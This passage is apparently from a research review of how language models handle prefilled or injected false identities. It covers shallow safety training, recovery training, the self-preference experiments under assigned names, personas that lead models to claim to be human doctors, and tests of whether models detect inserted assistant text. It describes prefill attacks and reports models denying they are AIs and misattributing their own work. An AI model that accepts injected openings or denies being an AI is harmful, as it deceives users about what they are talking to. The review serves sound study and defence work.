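Later researchers mostly accept this pattern but disagree about its cause. Lyu and colleagues derive it from autoregressive consistency. If a model already gives the right next token a probability of 0.99, the loss for that token is about 0.01, so training barely changes the model's prediction there. At a probability of 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3. They prove that if the base model is nearly certain how the reply continues, updates at later positions must be small at the beginning of training.

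Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, but it isn't near certainty. They acknowledge that the measurement supports the general tendency but not the exact condition in the proof. They also argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model tends to continue what it has started at any point in a reply.

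*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the loss itself concentrates training on the start of the reply. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters that shape them receive training signals from many terms in the loss, while the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. On this account, any training that sums a loss over tokens will have the same effect.

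*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that this can't be the whole explanation. In its tests on three models, average suppression of unwanted tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with a staged method. So how shallow the effect is depends on how the developer trains the model, even if the loss favours early tokens.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment and a decision before the reply. The effect of training spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards, so the method moved the effect earlier rather than extending it through the whole reply. Changing the decision also changed how safe the reply was.

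### From refusals to names

A model that is unlikely to write a false opening isn't necessarily likely to correct one it is given, and this applies to identity as much as to any other topic. Identity examples like Marin's also don't include recoveries from a false opening. Tsui's results make it plausible that a model would correct a false name more readily in a user's message than in its own turn, although Tsui didn't test names.

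The claim about the first few tokens applies less well to identity training. A base model can continue a refusal without further training, but it can't complete "I was trained by the" with "Marin Community", because it has probably never seen that name. The training loss is large wherever the model has to supply a new fact, and the maker's name often comes in the middle or at the end of a sentence, so identity training may change predictions well beyond the opening.

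If so, a partial prefill could lead the model to give a false name but its true maker. Training has made the real maker's name likely after words such as "made by", and some of that effect may remain even when the words before them are "I am Meridian-4". Whether this happens depends on how closely the model has tied the maker's name to its own name, which the refusal studies can't show.

The content of the reply also matters. When a reply starts to comply with a harmful request, each further sentence gives the model another reason to stop, if its training covers text that far into a reply. "I am Meridian-4" is harmless, so a model may have learned little that would make it stop. But pretraining data includes a body of text about ChatGPT and Claude and none about an invented assistant, so the model may have less to draw on in the new role. The first point would make a model more likely to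 accept an invented name and the second less likely, though the refusal experiments support neither.

### Training a model to recover

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing cases. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The model learned to produce the refusal given the first *k* tokens of the harmful reply, with *k* equal to 0 half the time and otherwise between 1 and 100. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Training then had a much greater effect on later tokens, and the model's general usefulness fell only slightly.

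For identity, the matching loss would be

−log P(correction | *q*, first *k* tokens of *f*)

An example might begin "I am Meridian-4, made by" and continue with a correction that gives the model's real name and maker. Qi and colleagues note that their examples read unnaturally, which is one reason neither human writers nor the model would be likely to produce them. An example in which a speaker gives the wrong name and takes it back mid-sentence is also unnatural and unlikely to be written.

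The evidence from harmless errors is mixed. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 replies that contained corrections, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the replies had nothing to do with mathematics. This is encouraging for identity because it suggests that a model can learn a general habit of correcting itself without seeing examples of every kind of mistake.

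In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on solutions that began with one wrong step. The model then solved 24% of 100 problems with a flawed start, compared with 19% for a version trained only on clean problems. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The training prompt also included an instruction to correct any errors the model noticed, whereas a prefilled identity claim usually comes without one.

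*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes training in which a model is given flawed reasoning and continues from it. The paper reports that this made models safer than standard methods did. Similar training for identity would start the model's reasoning with "I am Meridian-4, so I should" and reward the model for giving its real name in the answer.

Recovery training may not work far beyond the openings the developer includes in it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with this training on much longer bad openings. The training helped with short openings but helped less as they got longer, and they write that it "merely pushes the failure point deeper". A model that learns to reject a false name in its first sentence might still accept one after three pages written as Meridian-4.

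Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's activations still carried a clear sign that the reply had gone wrong. A probe detected this sign best when they interrupted the reply and reinserted the tokens that open an assistant turn. This often made the model stop and refuse, without further training. In identity training examples, the reply also starts directly after those tokens, so reinserting them might bring back a model's trained name. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test with an open-weight model.

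Recovery training for names also has a drawback that matters less in arithmetic. A model that learns to retract unfamiliar names may contradict a company that has properly renamed it in a system prompt, or drop a character that the user asked for. To avoid this, a developer would need examples in which the name in the opening is legitimate and the model keeps it. The model would then have to learn to tell when a name is false, which is often impossible from the opening alone.

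### Character training after an out-of-character reply

Character training shapes an assistant's traits, such as warmth or humour, and some developers hope it also makes the assistant persona harder to displace. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to each take on one of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. In the first stage, called distillation, the model learned to prefer a stronger model's in-character replies to its own ordinary ones. In the second, it trained on 12,000 texts it had written in character: reflections on itself and conversations with a copy of itself.

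In a test that Maiya and colleagues call a prefill attack, the original model, without character training, answered a user's question. The user then said "Tell me more", and the character-trained model wrote the next turn. The test therefore supplied a complete earlier reply, not the opening of an unfinished one. A classifier predicted the character from the character-trained model's turn. They report the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly.

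| Model | After distillation only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Models with both stages of training were more likely to return to their characters after a turn in the ordinary assistant style. The second stage may have helped because its ten-turn conversations gave the models practice in staying in character for longer. All of that practice followed in-character text, however, so the improvement after an out-of-character turn suggests that training can carry over to openings it didn't include.

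The test is fairly gentle, because the inserted turn was bland and complete and contained no claim to be from a different assistant.

The experiment measured traits, not names, and one can change without the other. When asked for its biography, the version of Llama with a relaxed character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Its personality had changed, but it still identified itself as Llama, made by Meta. A model could also do the reverse and call itself Meridian-4 while writing in its usual manner. A proper test would prefill the false name and record, sentence by sentence, whether models with and without character training correct it.

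### Closing the assistant turn

A provider can also refuse to let anyone else start the model's reply, as Anthropic now does for its newer models. The user then can't choose *f*, so P(own name | *q*) matters again. Refusing works immediately and needs no training, but it leaves P(correction | *q*, *f*) unchanged.

A developer can still put the false name in an earlier assistant turn, as Wang and colleagues did with preferences. The model then starts its reply directly after the tokens that open its turn, where identity training should have the most influence. But a model that stays consistent with its earlier turns may repeat the false name. This could affect the name the model gives more or less than a prefill would.

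Closing the turn doesn't help with open-weight models, and it can't stop a model from producing a false opening itself, as DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did when it began its reasoning as ChatGPT. Whether the model then returns to its own name depends on the same probability of correction.

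## How far models accept rival and invented identities

A model's acceptance of a false name can be divided into four grades, each of which needs its own test. In continuation, the model only finishes the sentence and leaves the name uncorrected. In elaboration, it invents a maker and a history to go with the name. In persistence, it keeps the name when the user asks about it. In transfer, it starts to behave differently.

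### Four grades of acceptance

A model continues a prefill if it finishes the sentence in line with the supplied identity. Given "I am Meridian-4, made by", writing "Meridian Labs" counts as continuation, but writing the real maker's name or breaking off to correct itself does not. Some continuation is only grammatical sentence completion, and a control can measure how much. For the control, the same model could complete "The assistant in this story is Meridian-4, made by", where the name belongs to a character. If the model supplies an invented company in 95% of the story completions and 90% of the first-person ones, its own identity has made very little difference.

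Elaboration means adding details that nobody supplied and fit the false identity. After the prefill "I am Meridian-4.", a model might write that Meridian Labs released it in 2025 for use in hospitals. To test for elaboration, a researcher can let the reply continue, or ask for a short history, and then check it for contradictions and for facts about the real maker. Repeating the test shows whether the details stay the same. A model that names Meridian Labs as its maker in one reply and Northfield AI in the next has elaborated both times, but inconsistently.

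Persistence means that the model keeps the false name when asked about its identity later. The researcher asks "Which company trained you?" and then "Is Meridian-4 your real name?", and records how often the model keeps the false name after each question. The false claim is now in a finished assistant turn and the model starts each new reply itself, so it can reject the name without correcting itself mid-sentence. The follow-up questions shouldn't repeat the false name more than necessary, because a user who says "Thanks, Meridian-4" has supplied it again.

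Transfer means that a false name changes behaviour unrelated to the name. A model prefilled as "Meridian-4" might refuse different requests or make more mistakes in arithmetic. The test compares the model's work after a false prefill with its work after a prefill that gives its real name, on tasks that mention neither name. It also needs a second invented name, such as "Cobalt". If both invented names cause the same change, the cause is probably the loss of the usual name rather than anything the model associates with "Meridian-4".

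A model can reach a later grade without reaching the earlier ones, so a single acceptance score would not show which grades it reached. For example, it might give its real name as soon as someone asks but still write in the style of the character it has just denied being.

### What a direct test would need

A reader of the March 2026 sweep proposed prefilling a wrong name before the identity questions. This test would measure continuation and persistence together. It would need a baseline without prefill, because some models misname themselves unprompted.

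The test should also give the same models each name in a system prompt and in a leading question. Otherwise, a high rate of acceptance after a prefill might only show that the model accepts names however they are given. With 240 replies per condition, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a difference of less than 9 points between a rival's name and an invented one.

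The closest large set of measurements has exactly that number of queries in most conditions. It uses system prompts, so its results show what happens when a developer tells a model who it is, which the model may treat as an instruction.

### The self-preference experiments

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own names and whether that preference shifts when the name changes. They mainly used a word-association task. The prompt gives a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and 16 words, half positive ("love", "peace") and half negative ("war", "agony"). The model writes one of the names after each word. The score is the share of words sorted in the model's favour, with positive words paired with its own name and negative words with its rival's. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means every word was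 sorted in the model's favour.

On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly preferred themselves, with average scores between 0.867 and 0.984 over 80 conversations per pairing. When Lehr and colleagues repeated each GPT-4o test 240 times through OpenAI's developer API, its scores were not detectably different from chance (0.513 against Claude and 0.527 against Gemini).

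The most likely cause is the system prompt. OpenAI appears to start each conversation on its website with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI," but the API adds no such line. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o showed no preference through the API because it lacked information about which model it was.

Their own check supports this only in part. When asked openly which model it was, GPT-4o usually answered through the API that it was based on GPT-4. It went wrong when the question assumed another name. Asked 20 times which version of Claude it was, it routinely said Claude 2.0 and only once denied being Claude. GPT-4o could usually name the right family but showed no preference for it, which suggests that a name already in the conversation affected the model's associations more than the name it had learned in training.

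Lehr and colleagues next wrote the name into the system prompt themselves. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either their real identity or that of the rival each was about to compare itself with. Some rivals were real models, and one was invented: "You are Kingo, a large language model trained by Ramp AI." The table gives each model's average preference for its real name.

| Model and comparison | System prompt with its real name | System prompt with the other name |
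|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o against Kingo | 0.923 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Kingo | 0.915 | 0.055 |

A single sentence giving GPT-4o a different identity almost completely reversed its preference for its own name, and this worked as well for Kingo as for two famous competitors. The preference for OpenAI over Ramp AI also reversed, from 0.996 under GPT-4o's real name to 0.000 as Kingo. As Kingo, GPT-4o gave every positive word to Ramp AI, a company it could only have heard of in the sentence that gave it the new identity.

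Gemini against GPT is the exception. After reading that it was ChatGPT, Gemini lost most of its preference for itself but didn't come to prefer GPT. Its average of 0.556 was not significantly different from chance, although it favoured Gemini in 137 of 240 replies and GPT in 101. A second version of the task tested which name the model treated as its own by replacing the positive and negative words with ones like "me" and "mine" or "they" and "theirs". Gemini gave nearly all the first-person words to Claude when told that it was Claude, but split them almost evenly when told that it was ChatGPT. It hadn't fully adopted the ChatGPT identity, which helps explain why it didn't come to prefer GPT.

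Gemini's answers to leading questions show the same difference. It typically replied that Google had trained it when asked which version of GPT it was, but when asked which version of Claude it was, it usually accepted that it was Claude and said that Anthropic had trained it.

Lehr and colleagues also told four open-weight models that they were a rival model, and each one's score for its real name fell. Llama 3.3 70B's score dropped from 0.643 to 0.063 under the name Qwen. The preference reversed less completely in Qwen3 VL and Mistral Large 3, whose scores fell to 0.318 and 0.393. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.958 to 0.606 under the name Mistral, so it still slightly preferred its own name.

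Lehr and colleagues deliberately ran their main experiments on models that did not reliably give their own names. They also questioned four reasoning models, which gave the right model family in 314 of 320 answers, even when the question assumed a wrong one. A false system prompt might have less effect on models like these, whose trained self-description is stronger.

### Priming and role-play

A simpler explanation is priming, in which a model associates good words with whichever name it has just read. Lehr and colleagues tested this with system prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT", which contain the name but deny the identity. If mentioning the name were enough, these prompts would have increased the preference for GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" did.

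Lehr and colleagues tested three wordings of the denial on each of two models, with mixed results. In four of the six experiments, the model showed a weaker preference for its real name when that name was denied than when the rival's was, and three of those differences were statistically significant. In the other two, denying the real name produced the stronger preference, and both differences were significant. Lehr and colleagues describe the negation experiments as decisive support for their account, which is too strong, although they accept that priming may have some effect.

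They also ran this control only with GPT and Gemini. It would be more useful for Kingo, because everything the model has read about Kingo is in the system prompt. A prompt such as "The user's previous assistant was Kingo" would test whether the model associates good words with an unfamiliar name even when the name isn't its own.

The other explanation is role-play. A model told that it is Kingo might write what a loyal Kingo would write. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a role should drop its bias if the role includes being "neutral and unbiased", so they added those words to the system prompt. Gemini's scores hardly changed. GPT-4o's preference for its real name fell from 0.943 to 0.835, but when told it was Gemini, it still favored Gemini almost every time. GPT-4o also began refusing the task, 156 times in all, with this instruction and a milder one.

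This shows that the preference is hard to switch off with an instruction. It is weaker evidence against role-play, because people are often biased while claiming to be fair, and a character can be too. The prompt also never told the models to stop being ChatGPT or Gemini.

In another test, with no assigned name, both models paired positive words with "me" and negative words with "not me" or "them". Lehr and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic link between the self and good things, since the models had no role to play. But as they note in their introduction, people tend to write favourably about themselves. A model that has learned to predict such writing would produce the same associations. Word choices alone probably can't show which explanation is right, which is one reason to look at activations as well.

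### From word lists to decisions

The word lists measure something between elaboration and transfer, because the model goes beyond the sentence it was given but the task is still about the name. Lehr and colleagues came closer to transfer with three invented business decisions. The model rated a job candidate who praised one AI model and dismissed another, or a security product or hospital chatbot built on one of those AI models.

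Under their real names, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option connected with their own model family in 59.5% of matchups, averaged over the 12 versions of the experiment. Under a rival's name, they did so in 28.3%. For example, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. As ChatGPT, it gave the chatbot that ran on GPT an average of 4.77 and the one that ran on Gemini 4.61. As Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12.

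So a false name can affect advice that someone might act on. However, each case mentioned the AI models by name, so the model didn't have to apply its new identity to an unrelated task. The effect also seems weaker when the question is less directly related to the name. Preferences between AI companies mostly followed the assigned identity, but preferences between their chief executives changed much less. Gemini's score for preferring Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman was 0.963 under its real name and 0.949 when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was ChatGPT. These experiments didn't measure effects on refusals or arithmetic, which are even less related to the name.

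The experiments didn't measure whether an accepted identity persists either. Every query was a new conversation with a single message, and the system prompt was still in place when the model answered.

### Asking a model whether it would switch

Another experiment tested whether models would like a different identity from the one they were given. Researchers gave each of 15 models a description of itself in the system prompt and asked it to rate a switch to each of seven descriptions, from −2 to +2. The descriptions all used the model's real name but differed in how they defined the model, for example as its trained weights or its character.

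Models rated those two accounts at almost +0.6 on average. A description made up mainly of rules scored −0.96, and a version of the weights account with added contradictions scored −1.72. Models seem to clearly prefer a coherent identity.

Models also tended to keep the identity they already had. When researchers offered six coherent identity descriptions, models ranked their current one first in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the description. But models given only a name and the words "an AI assistant" chose to switch in 84% of trials. A bare "You are Meridian-4" may therefore be easier to replace than a name with a history, though the experiment didn't test false names.

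A follow-up experiment tested whether a model would keep an incoherent identity if it started with one. Five models received descriptions with built-in contradictions, such as one that called other copies of the model both companions and strangers. Averaged over the models, the assigned incoherent description received the highest rating in 36 of 48 comparisons and the second highest in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this preference. Grok sometimes pointed out contradictions in the alternatives but missed those in its own description. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own description, but in some replies it set them aside as deliberate insertions and kept the rest.

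Coherence therefore matters more when a model is considering a new identity than when it already has one. If the same is true of false names, an inconsistent story about Meridian Labs might not be enough to make a model give up the name. However, the ratings may exaggerate how attached models are to an assigned identity. The assigned description was among the options, and a model could rate it highly just because it matched the system prompt.

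### False claims to be human

A model that calls itself Meridian-4 can still describe itself as an AI and keep most of its trained self-description. A claim to be human contradicts much more of it. Nearly every chat model also learns to say that it is an AI, whereas each model's name appears mainly in its own training. One would therefore expect models to resist a human identity more strongly than a different name.

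Models resist claiming a human identity when they have no role to play, but a short system prompt is often enough to change this. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired their knowledge. With an empty system prompt or one describing an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers. With a system prompt that assigned a human profession, they did so in 36.2%. The rate ranged from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and some models claimed to have attended medical school and completed residencies.

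The neurosurgeon role seems to have weakened as the conversation went on. Only 3.8% of first answers in that role acknowledged being an AI, but the average over all four answers was 24.0%, so the rate in the last three must have been about 31%. However, the later questions asked about reasoning and limitations, and may simply have been better at drawing out the truth.

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) used 20 versions of a question to ask six text models outright whether they were AIs, which Diep didn't do. Most of the models nearly always disclosed that they were AIs when the system prompt described a helpful assistant. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman named Jane, brought the disclosure rate below 50% for most models. An instruction to stay in character lowered it further, and an explicit ban on admitting to being AI brought it below 1.5% for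 every model. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the prompt with the ban raised the rate, but not above 25%.

Newer models differ widely. *RealityTest* (2026) asked 17 text models direct questions written by people in five languages. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and no instruction about disclosure. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI in 92% of answers, GPT-5.1 in 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 66% and GPT-4o in 13%. The lowest rate was 8%. Question wording explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%), so a test with one fixed question could be misleading.

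These rates measure how often models disclosed being an AI, and the remaining answers weren't all claims to be human. Gausen and colleagues and *RealityTest* both count an evasive answer as a failure to disclose. Diep counts an answer that mentions being an AI as disclosure, even if the model otherwise stays in character.

These figures therefore do not show that models accept a false name more readily than a false claim to be human. GPT-4o accepted both, but one experiment measured word associations and the others measured answers to questions. A fair comparison would use the same model and questions, and change only the system prompt from "You are Meridian-4, an AI made by Meridian Labs" to "You are Jane, a nurse from Leeds".

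In his second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and added one sentence, "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." The rate at which models disclosed that they were AIs rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and stating that the role was role-play lowered it to 12.4%. Many of the models that had passed for surgeons could evidently still say that they were AIs, but had treated the role as a reason not to. The effect varied by model, from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5.

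Experiments with false names could usefully include the same sentence permitting the model to be honest. If the model then gave its real name despite being told "You are Kingo", it had probably been following an instruction when it called itself Kingo. A prefill contains no instruction to stay in character, so the permission might have less to override. But it would have to override words that the model appears to have already said.

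### Rival names and invented names

There are two reasons to expect a model to accept an invented name more easily than a rival's. Identity training often includes denials of being a real competitor, as Marin's does for when a user says the assistant is Gemini, but it is unlikely to include denials of being Kingo. A model's training data also contains facts that count against a rival's name, such as that Google makes Gemini, but nothing that contradicts a claim to be Kingo.

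On the other hand, a model given an invented name such as Kingo has to make up everything about that assistant. A model told that it is Claude can draw on a great deal of text by and about Claude, and it may already be inclined to give that name. This difference should matter less for continuation, where any plausible company name will do, than for elaboration and transfer, where the model needs some idea of how the other assistant behaves.

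The self-preference results slightly favour the first view. When Lehr and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was ChatGPT, Claude or Kingo, its preference for its real name fell by 0.43, 0.78 and 0.86 respectively. Its preference for Google over the company behind the false name fell in the same order, by 0.41 for OpenAI, 0.61 for Anthropic and 0.76 for Ramp AI. The GPT-4o results add little evidence because its preference for its own name fell almost to zero under all three false names.

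Gemini usually denied being GPT but usually agreed that it was Claude, and the system prompts also worked better for Claude than for GPT. Gemini's responses to these two real rivals differed more than its responses to Claude and the invented name Kingo, so "rival" may be too broad a category. Acceptance seems to depend on whether the model has learned to reject that particular name.

Kingo is also only one name, and it differs from Claude in several ways at once. It is unfamiliar, nobody has trained the model to deny it, and it has no reputation. Adding more invented names wouldn't separate these differences, but training could. A developer could take an open-weight model and make up 40 assistant names, divided at random into four groups of ten:

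| | No trained denials | Trained denials |
|---|---|---|
| No background text | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Background text describing a maker and a character | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The training data for groups 2 and 4 would include conversations in which users suggest the name and the assistant corrects them. The data for groups 3 and 4 would include articles and sample conversations that give each assistant a history and a recognisable style. The developer would then prefill all 40 names and score the replies for each grade.

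If trained denials protect a model from rival names, it should accept the names in groups 2 and 4 less often than those in groups 1 and 3. This comparison would also show whether practice in correcting users carries over to a false name in the model's own turn, which identity training leaves open. If a stored character makes a name easier to accept, groups 3 and 4 should show more elaboration and transfer than groups 1 and 2, even if the model finishes the first sentence equally often in all four.

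## Whether models notice that the words are not their own

A model that continues from "I am Meridian-4" may still be able to tell that it didn't write those words. Researchers usually test this by asking the model, after its reply, whether any of the earlier assistant text came from someone else. If it correctly answers yes, it has detected the prefill. A model resists the prefill when its reply moves back toward its usual answer, whether or not it ever reports that anything was wrong.

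The main experiments have used harmless preferences, stray words, unexpected topics and harmful requests. They didn't use false names, so applying their results to names is an inference.

### Four combinations

Suppose a developer prefills "I am Meridian-4, made by" and the user later asks the model whether it wrote its whole reply. The model could respond in four ways, whose labels come from Wang and colleagues. The examples are invented.

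| | Later says that someone else wrote the opening | Later says that it wrote everything |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its usual name | Explicit resistance: it breaks off, gives its real name and maker, and later disowns the opening. | Implicit resistance: it writes "Actually, I'm" and its real name, but later treats the false name as its own slip. |
| Keeps the false name | Explicit compliance: it writes "Meridian Labs" and describes its work there, but later disowns the opening. | Implicit compliance: it writes "Meridian Labs" and later says that the whole reply was its own. |

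A researcher can't distinguish the two kinds of compliance from the first reply alone. Both count as continuation, the first grade of acceptance, but a model that later disowns the opening has accepted much less than one that claims it.

### What a model has to go on

Since prefilled tokens carry no mark, a model that happened to write "I am Meridian-4" itself would afterwards be reading exactly the same tokens, with the same activations. No model can tell these two cases apart from the text alone. It can only judge whether the words are ones it was likely to write:

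odds(inserted | text) = odds(inserted) × P(text | someone else) ÷ P(text | model)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an insertion are 1 to 1,000 before accounting for the text. Someone inserting text would choose this opening one time in ten, and the model would write it one time in 10,000. The opening is therefore 1,000 times more likely if someone inserted it than if the model wrote it, which makes the odds even. If a warning about prefills had raised the starting odds to 1 to 10, the final odds would be 100 to 1.

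Models may not do this calculation, but based on it, a prefill that matches what the model would have written anyway should be almost impossible to detect. A warning should increase both detection and false alarms.

### Inserted preferences

Wang and colleagues wanted to insert text that a model had no reason to reject except that the words were not its own. A model might reject a harmful opening because it refuses harmful requests, or a political opinion because it doesn't suit the assistant's character. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about everyday choices, each in seven wordings, and for each model kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. Eight models had enough to test.

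The inserted text was a piece of reasoning, the opening of an answer or a complete earlier turn, and it either supported or opposed the model's usual choice. After replying, the model was asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Wang and colleagues scored these answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of insertions detected + share of untouched replies claimed)

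A model that always said "not me" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 55% to 68%, depending on the type of text. It never disowned an untouched reply, and it detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that opposed its preference. In this test, its "not me" was good evidence of an insertion, but its "me" was weak evidence that the reply was untouched.

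The highest score, 67.6%, came from inserted reasoning, and a formatting clue probably explains much of it. Claude's service doesn't let outsiders prefill its hidden reasoning, so the inserted reasoning appeared in a visible block, which Claude Opus 4.5 rarely writes for casual questions. When the model explained how it had spotted inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure of this kind in 97% of cases. For prefilled openings, it mostly cited a voice unlike its own (76.6%) or claims to experiences and preferences that it doesn't have (57.2%). A false claim about who is speaking would seem to belong with such claims, though a model's explanation may not give the real cause.

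Resistance was almost unrelated to detection. Across all eight models, the three kinds of text and both directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and the resistance rate was only *r* = 0.08, so each explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases with inserted reasoning, more often than it detected the insertion.

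This correlation is partly low because four of the models almost never detected anything, so their detection scores could hardly vary. But the two also came apart within Claude Opus 4.5's own replies:

| Inserted text | Detected it but kept the inserted preference | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

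Text inserted at the opening of an answer is the closest match to a prefilled name. In that position, Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely to go along with the text and later disown it than to resist it without reporting it. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, the model was far more likely to give its usual choice and report nothing wrong with that turn. Results for one kind of insertion may therefore not predict results for the other.

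When Claude Opus 4.5 resisted, it used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" in 62.6% of replies and openly corrected the earlier text in only 26.7%. For example, after an opening that praised colour-coded folders, it completed the unfinished sentence and then said that it would lean toward text labels. A model given "I am Meridian-4, made by" might likewise write "Meridian Labs" before giving its real name. A test that checked only the first few words would count that reply as accepting the false identity.

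### Style and preference

To find out what the models were reacting to, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text, changing only its style and keeping its position and arguments. They report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

For Claude Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.73, while arguing against the model's preference multiplied them by 1.74. If the detection rate had started at 20%, rewording would have raised it to about 54% and an opposing argument to about 30%. Rewording also multiplied the odds by 5.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

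Preference affected resistance much more than rewording did. An opposing argument multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4 in the eight models, while rewording had small effects in different directions.

Part of the preference effect follows from the measure of resistance, which counts a model as resisting when its final choice differs from the one in the inserted text. A model that ignored all insertions would count as resisting every argument against its usual choice and none of the arguments for it. The more informative result is that an unfamiliar style increased resistance so little.

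The claim that style drives detection also rests on the three Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash, the only other model that detected insertions reliably enough to analyse, responded to preference (3.72) but not to style (0.99).

A short prefill such as "I am Meridian-4" has almost no style to recognise, but it conflicts with an answer that most models give very consistently. If names behave like preferences, models should resist such a prefill more often than they notice that they didn't write it. But names may behave differently, because a claim about who made a model is true or false, unlike a preference for indie games.

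### Asking in a different way

The "me" or "not me" question mentioned prefill attacks. When Wang and colleagues removed that phrase, Claude Opus 4.5 was worse at detecting text it had not written. Letting the model reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96% for inserted reasoning, and from near chance to about 70% for complete earlier turns. The main results therefore understate what the model can detect when it reasons first.

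A warning in the system prompt had a similar effect, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. The warning also made the model overcorrect when nobody had inserted anything. In one condition, false signs of resistance rose from 1% to 12%.

Models rarely point out unprompted that a turn attributed to them is not their own. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to judge whether a turn was original. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a score equivalent to rating a replaced turn more suspicious than an original one 80% of the time. But when the instruction was just to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement.

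One of these replies came after an inserted turn in which the assistant boasted about fraud. Claude Opus 4.5 answered that it wouldn't actually say such things and that it was an AI assistant made by Anthropic. This shows that a model can return to its trained self-description after inserted text that never mentioned its name. Wang and colleagues chose the example because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

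A model can disown text without recognising that someone else wrote it. On long coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim a successful attempt as their own than a failed one. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost everything, including most of its own successful work. A model might similarly disown "I am Meridian-4" because the statement is wrong, without recognising that someone else put it there.

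### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

A model's answer to a question is only one place to look for recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for it in the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. They measured entropy, the model's uncertainty:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum is over every possible next token. H, measured in nats, is 0 when one token has probability 1 and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

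Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no difference, while those with about 70 billion showed a difference of 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The difference remained when all five models were told to write as a pirate or a scientist. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest entropy when it both wrote and read the text as the default assistant.

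This effect comes from the training after pretraining. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared four stages of OLMo-3 32B:

| Training stage | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No clear difference |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | Lower, but only in the assistant turn |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | Lower in the assistant turn, in the user turn and outside the chat format |
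| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower everywhere, by a larger margin |

The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, the first stage in which the model learned from replies it generated during that stage. A model therefore doesn't need to be trained on such replies to treat its own output differently.

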